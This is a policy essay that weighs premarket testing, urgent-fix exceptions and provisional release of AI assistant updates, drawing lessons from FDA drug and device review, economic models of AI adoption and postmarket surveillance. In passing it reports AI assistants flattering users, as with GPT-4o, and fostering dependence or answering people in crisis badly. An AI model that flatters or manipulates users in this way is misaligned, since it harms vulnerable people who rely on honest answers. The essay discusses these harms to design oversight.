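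Stricter rules do not always prevent the harm that inspired them. Regulation (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe thalidomide could have passed the tests the 1962 law required. Similarly, a long delay for cybersecurity tests would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery.

### How strict approval should be

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2017) calculates the best approval standard for each of 25 deadly diseases. It uses data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

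A standard trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" found that the chance should be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no good treatment. Patients had so little time and so few alternatives that rejecting a working drug was much worse than approving an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard.

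An update that is exactly as bad as the margin allows also has a 2.5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test described earlier. By the reasoning of Isakov and colleagues, that figure should vary too. A rule could allow weaker evidence for an update that seems to greatly improve answers to people in crisis, and require stronger evidence for one that only makes the assistant more entertaining. The calculation for drugs relied on national statistics about death and disability, but nobody has comparable figures for the harms and benefits of assistants.

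### Economic models of slow and fast release

Economists have recently studied how quickly society should adopt AI when nobody knows how harmful it will be. Their conclusions depend mainly on whether people can undo a release and how they learn about the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. The new one may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology only when:

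$$\text{yearly gain from adopting now} > \mu\,\lambda\,\eta\,L$$

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the long-run loss if it were stuck. In the main example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, so the risk of being stuck starts at about 0.5% a year. But with damage set at one to five times a sector's output, *L* is so large that full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because misuse would do more damage. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement favours faster adoption instead.

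If switching back were always possible, *η* and the right-hand side would both be zero, and there would be no reason to wait. This may not settle whether to delay an assistant that its developer can roll back, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone recognises the disaster as soon as it happens, so a reversible technology does no harm before its withdrawal. They also assume that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

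Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning, that harm shows itself only in use. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. If everyone uses it in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful and can stop. With *δ* as the weight given to the second period, the expected value of full release is:

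$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

This is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the expression above gives a plus.) Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9. Full release is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% if there were nothing to learn. If nobody could reverse the release, Gans's formula would support full release only up to a 15% chance.

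Sam Altman makes a similar argument when he says that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". But the developer of a popular assistant can learn from releasing an update to only some of its users. A trial on 1% of ChatGPT's users would include millions of people, so releasing the update to the other 99% at the same time would expose far more people to its risks while teaching the developer comparatively little.

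*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a trial release to a test group. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm, and a large enough test is certain to reveal it. The developer in the model is more optimistic than the regulator and bears little of the harm to others. The best policy in the model is to let low-risk products go ahead, limit uncertain ones to a test group, and then approve or withdraw those according to the results.

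Making developers pay for harm works less well in this model, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and bankruptcy limits what it can lose. The developer's interest diverges further from society's when users overlook harm to themselves, because they will pay full price for a product that damages them, as someone might for a flattering AI companion.

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor testing was sufficient alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. Gans, using another model, found that liability after the fact outperformed restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. The 2026 version also measures welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator's needless fear of AI is treated as correct by definition. The analysis therefore leaves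 out much of the problem of useful products being withheld.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by use with learning by waiting. They assume that nobody can reverse the technology's growth and that the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. The policy with the best worst-case result caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For an assistant, that would mean a staged release, with a limit on the share of users at each stage.

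### When a hold is worth its cost

Rollback restores the old software, but it can't undo a death or repair a friendship. Some dependence on an assistant may also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to stop students from using language models even after finding that the models harmed learning.

For harm that ends when the update does, a rough calculation shows when waiting pays. Let *p* be the probability that an update is harmful, *h* the harm per user per day, and *D* the number of days it would run before the developer noticed and withdrew it. Let *b* be the daily benefit of a good update and *T* the length of the hold. If the hold would catch every harmful update, it is worthwhile when:

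$$p\,h\,D > (1-p)\,b\,T$$

Suppose one update in 20 is harmful and the hold lasts 30 days. If the developer would catch the fault within five days, as OpenAI did in April 2025, a harmful update has to do at least 114 times as much harm per day as a good one does good to justify waiting. If nobody would notice for six months, it has to do only about three times as much. A long hold therefore makes most sense for harms that users don't report, such as growing dependence or plausible but wrong medical advice.

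### The arithmetic of waiting

A hold also keeps users on a less capable model. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. If that pace continues, a hold of *m* months leaves users with a model whose horizon is shorter by a factor of:

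$$2^{m/3.6}$$

In the same report, METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table starts from 27 hours and shows what users would have if a rule had held each model back. Its last column assumes Google keeps up its recent pace of four models in seven weeks, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

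| Hold | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Instead of 27 hours | Google models in testing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 22 hours | 2 |
| 90 days | 1.8 | 15 hours | 7 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 15 |

These factors exaggerate the loss to most consumers. METR's tasks are largely software work, and someone who wants help with a letter or a recipe gains little when a model can finish a 27-hour programming job instead of a 15-hour one. The tasks also don't measure whether the assistant gives good advice about a rash. An update that changes only an assistant's personality may not affect its time horizon. The loss would be larger for people who use the same model for demanding work, and some scientific or medical benefits might depend on this kind of ability.

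If Google could test several models at once, a 90-day hold would keep its users 90 days behind but would not slow the rate of new releases. If it had to finish one test before starting the next, it could release only about four models a year. It might then submit only its best models, so users would lose less than the last column suggests. Google would still need separate test groups for the models it submitted, and clinicians to review the results.

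### When the update is a repair

A testing requirement that delays a risky new feature can also delay the fix for a dangerous fault. Each week, a million or more people have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning. If an update gave better answers to 1% of them, holding it for 30 days would mean about 50,000 worse conversations, counting one per person each week.

The exception for urgent fixes suggested earlier would avoid this. To be usable, it needs a definition and some limits:

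- The developer has evidence that the current version is causing, or is about to cause, a serious harm named in the rule, such as encouraging self-harm or recommending dangerous doses.
- The fix changes only what is needed. A prompt edit, a filter, a routing change or a rollback would normally qualify, but a new base model would not.
- The developer first runs a short offline test, lasting hours, to check that the fix reduces the fault and doesn't make the assistant refuse ordinary questions on the subject.
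- The developer sends the reviewer its evidence the same day and completes the normal test within 30 days.

Besides calling ordinary updates urgent, a developer could bundle a popular new personality with a safety fix. It might also release an update it knows to be weak, then finish it without review through a series of "fixes". Publishing each developer's number of urgent fixes would help expose these tactics, as would automatically auditing any developer that uses the exception more than, say, four times a year.

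Removing an untested fix could bring back the original fault. It would be safer to leave the fix in place and penalize the developer by blocking its next ordinary update until it has finished testing the fix.

Many fixes, such as correcting outdated advice about a vaccine, are useful but not urgent. A short test of the assistant's answers on the affected topic should be enough for these fixes.

### Models and companies outside the rule

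Open-weight models are the hardest to cover with a testing rule. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and run it, and nobody can recall every copy. Under the economic models, this irreversibility would justify more caution for these releases than for ChatGPT. A rule can make the original developer test the model before publishing it, but it can't make someone who later removes the safeguards test the altered version.

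Foreign developers may publish models without following the rule. If their best open models were four months behind the best American assistants, a six-month hold on American releases would make the untested foreign models more capable than the American assistants available to the public. Some people would switch, probably including those who most wanted an assistant without restrictions. A 30-day hold would preserve most of the American lead and give people less reason to switch.

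A foreign company that sells an assistant to Americans is easier to regulate. The law can apply to any service offered in the country, and regulators can put pressure on app stores and payment companies. Italy's order against Replika, an app from an American company, is a precedent. A determined user could still reach a blocked website through a VPN, but most people use the assistant that is easiest to get.

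Many companion and advice apps run on another company's model. The app's maker writes the system prompt and knows the users, while the supplier trains the model and may change it at any time. If the rule covered only the supplier, nobody would test the finished product, and if it covered only the app's maker, the maker might discover a change after its users did. The rule should therefore cover both. The app's maker should test the whole assistant, and the supplier should give notice of changes, share its test results and keep the old version running until the app's maker finishes testing.

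Testing costs almost the same however many users a product has, which puts small developers at a disadvantage. Out of Control sums up the problem as "paperwork favors the powerful". The 30-day trial described earlier needs about 390 people in each of two groups. At $100 per person, that comes to $78,000, excluding staff. This is $1.56 per user for an app with 50,000 users, and about a hundredth of a cent per user for ChatGPT, which has 800 million.

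Excluding every small company from the rule would exempt some of the products most likely to foster dependence. The rule could instead let small developers share a test panel funded by a levy on the largest companies. It could also accept the supplier's results when an app changes only the name and appearance of an assistant that has already passed.

### The case against preapproval

Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that AI models are more like publications than drugs, and that the United States has long refused to require permission to publish. Laws on fraud and defamation punish the speaker afterwards. Castro is right that a ban before release is the kind of speech restriction American courts dislike most. But the courts have not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida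 hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to rule at an early stage that a chatbot's answers were protected. A test of whether an assistant recommends a lethal dose would be much easier to defend than a test of its opinions or tone.

Critics of preapproval also point to how long other reviews take. Castro cites five to nine years for a new aircraft, and Out of Control cites 10 to 15 years to develop a drug, while some AI models last only about 10 to 15 months. These figures are good reasons not to copy either system in full, but they are weak evidence against a 30-day test. The drug figure also covers all of development from discovery onwards, and most of that time is not FDA review. The better objection is that a short hold might grow as officials add requirements after each scandal. A statute could prevent this by setting a maximum as well as a minimum length, and by letting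 the developer release the product if the reviewer misses the deadline.

Castro adds that approval would turn technical decisions into political ones. Narrow tests and a right of appeal can reduce that danger but not remove it. He also expects determined attackers to get similar abilities from foreign or open models, whatever American companies do. That is a serious objection to an approval requirement meant to stop hackers, but it matters less for consumer protection, because most people harmed by a flattering assistant did not go looking for one. A rule that improves the most popular products helps these people even if worse products remain available.

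Out of Control argues that any judgement of safety must count the benefits that a delay postpones. A testing rule could require the reviewer to publish an estimate of how many people a hold affects and what they are likely to lose, and to reconsider the hold if early results are good. Officials would then have to answer for losses caused by delay as well as for bad approvals.

Both critics want voluntary testing instead of preapproval. Castro would give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models, and Out of Control supports shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. These measures would cause users little delay. But better-funded tests of cyberattacks and weapons would not show whether an update makes an assistant worse at talking to someone in distress. Lawsuits can cover that kind of harm, but only if the injured person recognises it, can prove what caused it and is still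 able to sue.

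## What happened when drug and device review was shortened

Congress and the FDA have spent more than 30 years trying to reduce the delays that critics of premarket review complain about. Some of their changes only made the agency decide faster. Others let companies sell a product before answering an important question about it, as long as they promised to answer it later. Whether companies kept those promises matters to anyone who wants to release an update to an AI assistant early and finish testing it afterwards.

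### Four faster routes for drugs

A drug for a serious condition can qualify for one or more of four programmes.

| Route | Began | What it shortens | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | 1992 | The agency's review | The FDA aims to decide within six months of filing instead of ten |
| Fast track | 1997 | Development and submission | The company meets the FDA more often and can submit finished parts of its application early |
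| Breakthrough therapy | 2012 | Development | Senior FDA staff help plan efficient trials for a drug whose early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatment |
| Accelerated approval | 1992 | The evidence needed before sale | The FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, and the company must then run a confirmatory study to check that the expected benefit is real |

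An agency with enough reviewers can shorten its review without asking for less evidence. Accelerated approval always leaves some questions to answer after a product goes on sale, and the other routes can too if they lead to smaller trials.

Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development Times, Clinical Testing, Postmarket Follow-up, and Safety Risks*, examined all 20 drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA approved for treatment in 2008. Eight received expedited review and 12 received standard review. The expedited drugs spent a median of 5.1 years in clinical development, compared with 7.5 years for the standard-review drugs. But companies had tested the expedited drugs' effectiveness on a median of only 104 patients taking the drug, compared with 580 for the standard-review drugs.

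By the rule of three, if none of 104 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as nearly 3%. With 580 patients, it could be as high as about 0.5%. Companies usually have safety data from other trials as well, so these figures overstate the uncertainty. In addition, some expedited drugs treat rare diseases, for which nobody could recruit 580 patients quickly.

The FDA attached 85 follow-up commitments to the 20 drugs. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of them and submitted results for another eight, which left 60% unfinished five years after approval. By then, five of the drugs had received a new or expanded boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American label. Moore and Furberg's totals show that companies often leave promised studies unfinished for years once they can sell the product. Because the totals combine expedited and standard drugs, they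 don't show that faster review caused the later warnings.

### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Cancer drugs have the longest record of accelerated approval. In a 2024 JAMA study, Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim followed cancer drugs given this approval from 2013 to 2023. They counted each approved use separately, since one drug may treat several cancers. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 46 of the 129 uses had been on the market for at least five years, long enough to expect evidence on whether they helped patients.

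Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of the 46 uses, meaning that patients lived longer or better. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, so at least nine uses received it without a trial showing that benefit. Companies had withdrawn another 22%, and trials for the remaining 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

Several conversions to regular approval relied on another surrogate endpoint. Among all 48 uses that the FDA had converted, including more recent ones, 40% had evidence of longer survival and 44% had evidence that the cancer took longer to grow or spread. Seven relied on tumour shrinkage, the kind of measure that often supports the early approval, and one was converted after a negative trial. Cliff pointed out that the FDA loses much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it is then harder for the agency to get further trials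 finished or to withdraw the drug.

*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found the same weakness in the design of the follow-up studies. Of 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017, 23 had confirmatory trials that all used only surrogate endpoints as their main measures. The FDA had allowed a median of 49 months for the trials. By the end of 2020, it had not converted 16 of the drugs to regular approval, and the companies had not finished the trials for nine of those.

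*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, published in 2025, followed 166 uses of cancer drugs approved from 1992 to 2022. The FDA had converted 102 to full approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still waiting. A third of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival. Drugs with a survival benefit reached full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. One explanation is that a large benefit takes less time to detect. Companies also have more reason to hurry when the results look good, so a regulator should worry about a late study.

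The strongest recent evidence for accelerated approval comes from *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Among patients with solid tumours treated outside trials, the study found better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs it covered than with existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. The patients were also not randomly assigned to treatments, so doctors may have given the new drugs to those who were already likely to do better. Still, for a rare cancer, this kind of comparison may be the only one available for years.

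Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, counted 15 withdrawals among 66 cancer uses approved since 2009, all for lack of benefit over standard treatment. These withdrawals don't by themselves show that early approval failed. If it never let through a drug that didn't work, the FDA would probably be requiring too much evidence before dying patients could get new drugs. The harm depends on how long patients keep taking drugs that don't work. For uses approved between 2013 and 2017, Cliff's group found that the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6.

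### Makena and the 2022 reform

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 12 years. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. Birth before 37 weeks was a surrogate for the baby's health, which was the outcome parents and doctors cared about.

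The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women. Its results, reported in March 2019, showed that the drug made no significant difference to early births or to the babies' health. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The agency withdrew approval in April 2023, so doctors could still prescribe the drug for four years after the trial failed.

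The FDA found no group in which the drug clearly worked. The manufacturer wanted to keep it available to women at higher risk while it did more research. Its defence had some merit, because most women in the confirmatory trial lived in Russia or Ukraine, and they had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the first trial. But early access had made the missing evidence harder to collect. American women could already get the treatment and had little reason to accept a placebo, which was partly why the trial had recruited abroad.

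Congress changed the law in December 2022, after the hearing on Makena but before the final decision. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the terms of the trial by the date of approval, and companies must report progress about every six months. The law also lets the agency withdraw approval more quickly. The company can meet senior officials and file a written appeal, but it can't insist on the kind of hearing that prolonged Makena's case. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally want the trial to have begun enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date.

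Some evidence suggests that starting confirmatory trials early helps. Fashoyin-Aje and colleagues, cancer specialists at the FDA, reported in 2022 that withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years when a confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and 7.3 years when it was not. Companies that start early may also be better organised in other ways, so requiring an early start might save less time than this difference suggests. Makena's confirmatory trial began in 2009, before approval, and still took about nine years. A rule requiring only that a study has started could lead to the same result. Requiring that most participants have enrolled would be safer.

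All 46 cancer uses with five years of follow-up received approval before the reform, so their results are not evidence of how well it works. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2020 lacked completed confirmatory trials, a backlog the new powers were meant to prevent.

### Decisions made close to a deadline

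Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a target date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before the target date were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They suspected that reviewers under pressure had missed problems.

Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later got a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter published these figures after the FDA found errors in the data behind the original ones, which were 14% and 3%.

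Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed many more. With so few cases, a handful of corrections can change the result, and later analyses have challenged it. Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longest over drugs with worrying data, so those drugs would reach the deadline more often even if nobody rushed.

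In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for the same behaviour around dates with no legal importance. The FDA issued 15% of its approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Regulators in Europe and Asia also approved unusually many drugs in December. Approvals rose in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, and before Thanksgiving in the United States. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more reports of hospital admissions, life-threatening reactions and deaths, even compared with other drugs for the same disease.

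Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies had timed their applications to get a hasty December review, or that drugs approved in December were more complex. They attribute the rush to officials wanting to finish pending work before the year ends. The evidence on harm is less certain, because doctors and patients report side effects unevenly and popular drugs attract more reports. The researchers estimated that the rushed approvals led to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they don't claim that the approvals did more harm than good overall.

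A fixed 30-day review of AI updates could create the same pressure. If ten developers each submitted five updates a year, a reviewer would have to decide on about one a week, and more before a holiday or a big product launch. The problem would be worse if developers could release an update whenever the reviewer missed the deadline, as suggested earlier to prevent endless delay. The public would then get an update that nobody had finished examining, whereas a drug stays off the market when its decision is late.

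Three changes could reduce the pressure without letting reviews drag on. If testing lasts 30 days, the reviewer's time should start when the test ends. Otherwise the last week of results, in which Kirk and colleagues saw much of their participants' sadness about losing the chatbot, would arrive on the day of the decision. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the update could go to a small share of users instead of all of them. Cohen and colleagues also propose a "holding tank", in which regulators re-examine some drugs approved during busy periods before giving a final go-ahead. That would be easier for an assistant than for a drug, because the developer can limit or reverse the release during the second review.

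### How a chain of equivalent devices can drift

Most devices that need a submission have always had a lighter route than drugs. Under 510(k) clearance, the FDA compares a device with an earlier one, called a predicate. Public Citizen explains that a newly cleared device may serve as a predicate for later submissions. A second device can then be cleared by comparison with the first, a third by comparison with the second, and so on. Each may be close to its predicate while the last is very different from the original, which may never have gone through a clinical trial.

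Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced the ASR XL, a metal hip implant from DePuy, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. None of the comparisons between new and earlier devices had required a clinical trial of the complete new design. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that 510(k) clearance, which relies on such comparisons, could not reliably screen devices for safety because the FDA had never assessed the safety of most of the original devices used for comparison.

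Faults can also pass from a device to later ones that use it as a predicate. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied devices with Class I recalls, the most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 for which they could identify predicates, 44% had at least one predicate that had itself had a Class I recall. Recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as similar devices without such recalls to have a predicate with a Class I recall. Some types of device are riskier than others, and matching can't remove every such difference. But the law usually allows a company to use a device as a predicate even after a voluntary recall for a serious fault.

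AI devices have a shorter record. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of performance on patients or their data, accounted for a disproportionate share of the recalls. The study can't establish that validation would have prevented them, partly because large companies with many users may find and report more faults. A recall can also be as small as a software patch. Even so, a test on patients before authorisation has a fair chance of finding the kinds of faults that come to light within a year.

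A rule that judged each version of an assistant by its similarity to the last would create the same sort of chain. Comparing each version with a fixed reference version limits how far the assistant can drift, but the device record suggests a further safeguard. When a developer withdraws a version because of a serious fault, it should test every later version that passed by comparison with the withdrawn one, including versions sold by other companies that built on the same model.

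### Patients before authorisation: the FDA's 2026 pilot

The FDA is now trying a shorter route for digital health devices. The agency set out the terms in *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) and invited companies to apply from January 2026. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the pilot includes products based on generative AI.

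A company in the pilot can supply a device for specific uses that the FDA has not authorised. The law still applies, but the agency says it does not intend to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation and the rules for experimental devices. The device must treat one of a few chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, depression and anxiety, under a clinician's supervision, and must not pose a potential for serious risk. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the arrangement to care provided under ACCESS, a new Medicare programme that ties payment to patients' results.

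Before selecting a company, the FDA may ask it for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. The company also proposes performance goals, a plan for analysing the results, a schedule for interim reports (perhaps every six months) and a date for submitting the device for normal review. Medicare can remove organisations with poor results from the payment programme, and it will publish their patients' outcomes. Most developers of consumer assistants offer fewer safeguards. However, the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

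The FDA named the first participant in the pilot, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. MedTech Dive reported that there were four by August. Of these, Limbic's service, Unpacked, is the closest to a consumer assistant. It gives people with anxiety or depression 20-minute telephone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Another participant, SonderMind, offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication, and excludes people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder.

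Those exclusions make the pilot safer but limit what it shows about assistants. People in a mental health crisis are among those most at risk from a bad chatbot, and ChatGPT can't screen them out before they use it. People who use an assistant alone also have no clinician supervising them.

Patients in the pilot give stronger consent than users in an ordinary A/B test. The FDA may choose not to enforce its usual research rules on informed consent and ethics boards, but Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says that patients must give "enhanced consent" after being told that the device is part of the pilot. A company could ask users of a consumer assistant for the same consent on screen.

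The pilot's main weakness is that its published terms set no common date for permission to expire. The FDA expects each company eventually to seek authorisation with the data it has collected, but the agency would have to negotiate a timetable with each one and decide what to do when a company falls behind. It had trouble doing that with cancer drugs, even though the law required their makers to complete confirmatory studies.

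### Terms for provisional release of an assistant

Provisional release would let a developer offer an update after a short test while a longer study continues. The schedule suggested earlier for a personality update, with results after 30 days before release and after 90 days later on, would work this way. To avoid the problems with accelerated approval, a rule could set these terms:

1. Everyone in the 90-day study joins before the provisional release and gets either the old or the new version at random. The main measure must be an outcome in people's lives, such as changes in wellbeing or in how they get on with others, and not another set of thumbs-up ratings.
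2. Permission expires 120 days after the study begins, which leaves 30 days after the last results for analysis and review.
3. If the developer has not shown by then that the update meets the agreed standard, it returns users to the last fully approved version. It can appeal, but the update stays withdrawn during the appeal.
4. Until then, only a limited share of users get the update, and the developer can't use it as the reference version for later tests.

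The expiry date shifts the burden of acting from the regulator to the developer. The FDA had to build a case against Makena while sales continued, so every delay helped the manufacturer. With an expiry date, delay hurts the developer, which has the best access to the data and can do the most to finish the study. The one exception should be a developer that has submitted everything on time and is waiting for a late reviewer. It could keep the update in limited release for a short, fixed extension.

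Random assignment has to happen before release to avoid the problem that sent Makena's trial abroad, because once everyone has the new version, no one is left for comparison. By the formula given earlier, a study with 1,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in wellbeing of about 0.13 standard deviations. That study would be large enough to find an effect on social satisfaction like the one Ibrahim and colleagues measured, but far too small to detect a rare psychiatric crisis.

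The cap on users matters for rare harms. If all 800 million ChatGPT users had the harmful update from the earlier invented example for 90 days, about 52,000 cases would begin before the permission expired. A 10% cap would reduce that to about 5,200, but it would also keep a good update from 720 million people for three months. The reviewer should therefore raise the cap for an update with strong evidence of benefit and lower it for one that mainly makes the assistant more engaging.

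AI developers have an advantage over drug makers when a product has to be withdrawn, since a rollback like OpenAI's takes about a day. Carpenter and Ezell describe drug approval as reversible in practice because the FDA can remove a product from the market, but removing Makena took years, most of them spent on argument and procedure. If a rule gave AI developers the same opportunities to contest a withdrawal while the product stayed in use, a bad update could last almost as long as a bad drug.

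Withdrawal may also be a weaker threat for software, because a drug company can lose years of sales, whereas an assistant's developer may plan to replace the version within months anyway. The developer could abandon an awkward study when the next update arrives and start again with a new provisional release. The rule should therefore require the developer to finish the study or prove that the new version does not have the suspected fault, and bar further provisional releases until it does. The developer also has to keep the last approved version ready to run, which requires computing capacity but costs little compared with a drug recall.

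Users may not want to return to an earlier version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying users within days. An update that makes people dependent would be the hardest to withdraw, and withdrawing it suddenly could hurt some of the people it had already harmed. Developers could give users some warning by telling them from the start that a version is provisional and when it may be withdrawn. For people who show signs of strong attachment, developers could also change the assistant's behaviour over several days and offer human support, unless the fault puts them in immediate danger.

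## What has to be watched after release

A drug can pass all its trials and still harm people, because trials usually miss harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 or take years to appear. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. Assistants also need monitoring after release, particularly if a regulator adopts the FDA's idea of accepting less certainty beforehand in return for closer monitoring.

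### How medicine finds the harms that trials missed

The basic tool is the adverse event report, which describes a harm that occurred during use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, but drug companies must report serious and unexpected adverse events within 15 days of learning of them. Device makers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions.

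The FDA used to keep drug reports in one database, FAERS, and device reports in another, MAUDE. On 11 March 2026 it began to merge these and several others into one system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. The new system publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months, and the agency planned to include device reports by the end of May. The launch did not change what companies have to report, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

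FDA staff screen the reports for signals, such as a cluster of liver injuries among people taking one drug. A signal is only a reason to investigate, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, and most harms never reach the database. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in 12 countries, in which a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported.

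Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis makes large areas of skin peel away and often kills. Canada had 674 cases over six years, but its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes an Australian hospital where staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary so much, a regulator can't estimate the true number of cases by multiplying the reports by a fixed figure.

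Publicity can distort reports too. After the blood thinner Pradaxa went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, partly because doctors were watching a new drug closely. The agency checked these reports with a pilot version of Sentinel, a system Congress had called for in 2007 to search health records. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, run the searches the FDA requests, and return summary results.

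In the Pradaxa search, new users of warfarin, the older alternative, had 1.8 to 2.6 times as many serious bleeds per day of treatment as new users of Pradaxa. The analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, so it was weak evidence that Pradaxa was safer. But it showed that the number of reports was a poor guide to which drug caused more bleeding. Sentinel can make such comparisons because its records include people who took something else, but it can't detect harms that nobody takes to a doctor.

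When the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can warn doctors, change a drug's label or press for its withdrawal. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) covers 222 new drugs and biological products that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of almost 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one major safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Events were more common among products that had accelerated approval or were approved close to the FDA's deadline, which supports the concern about rushed decisions.

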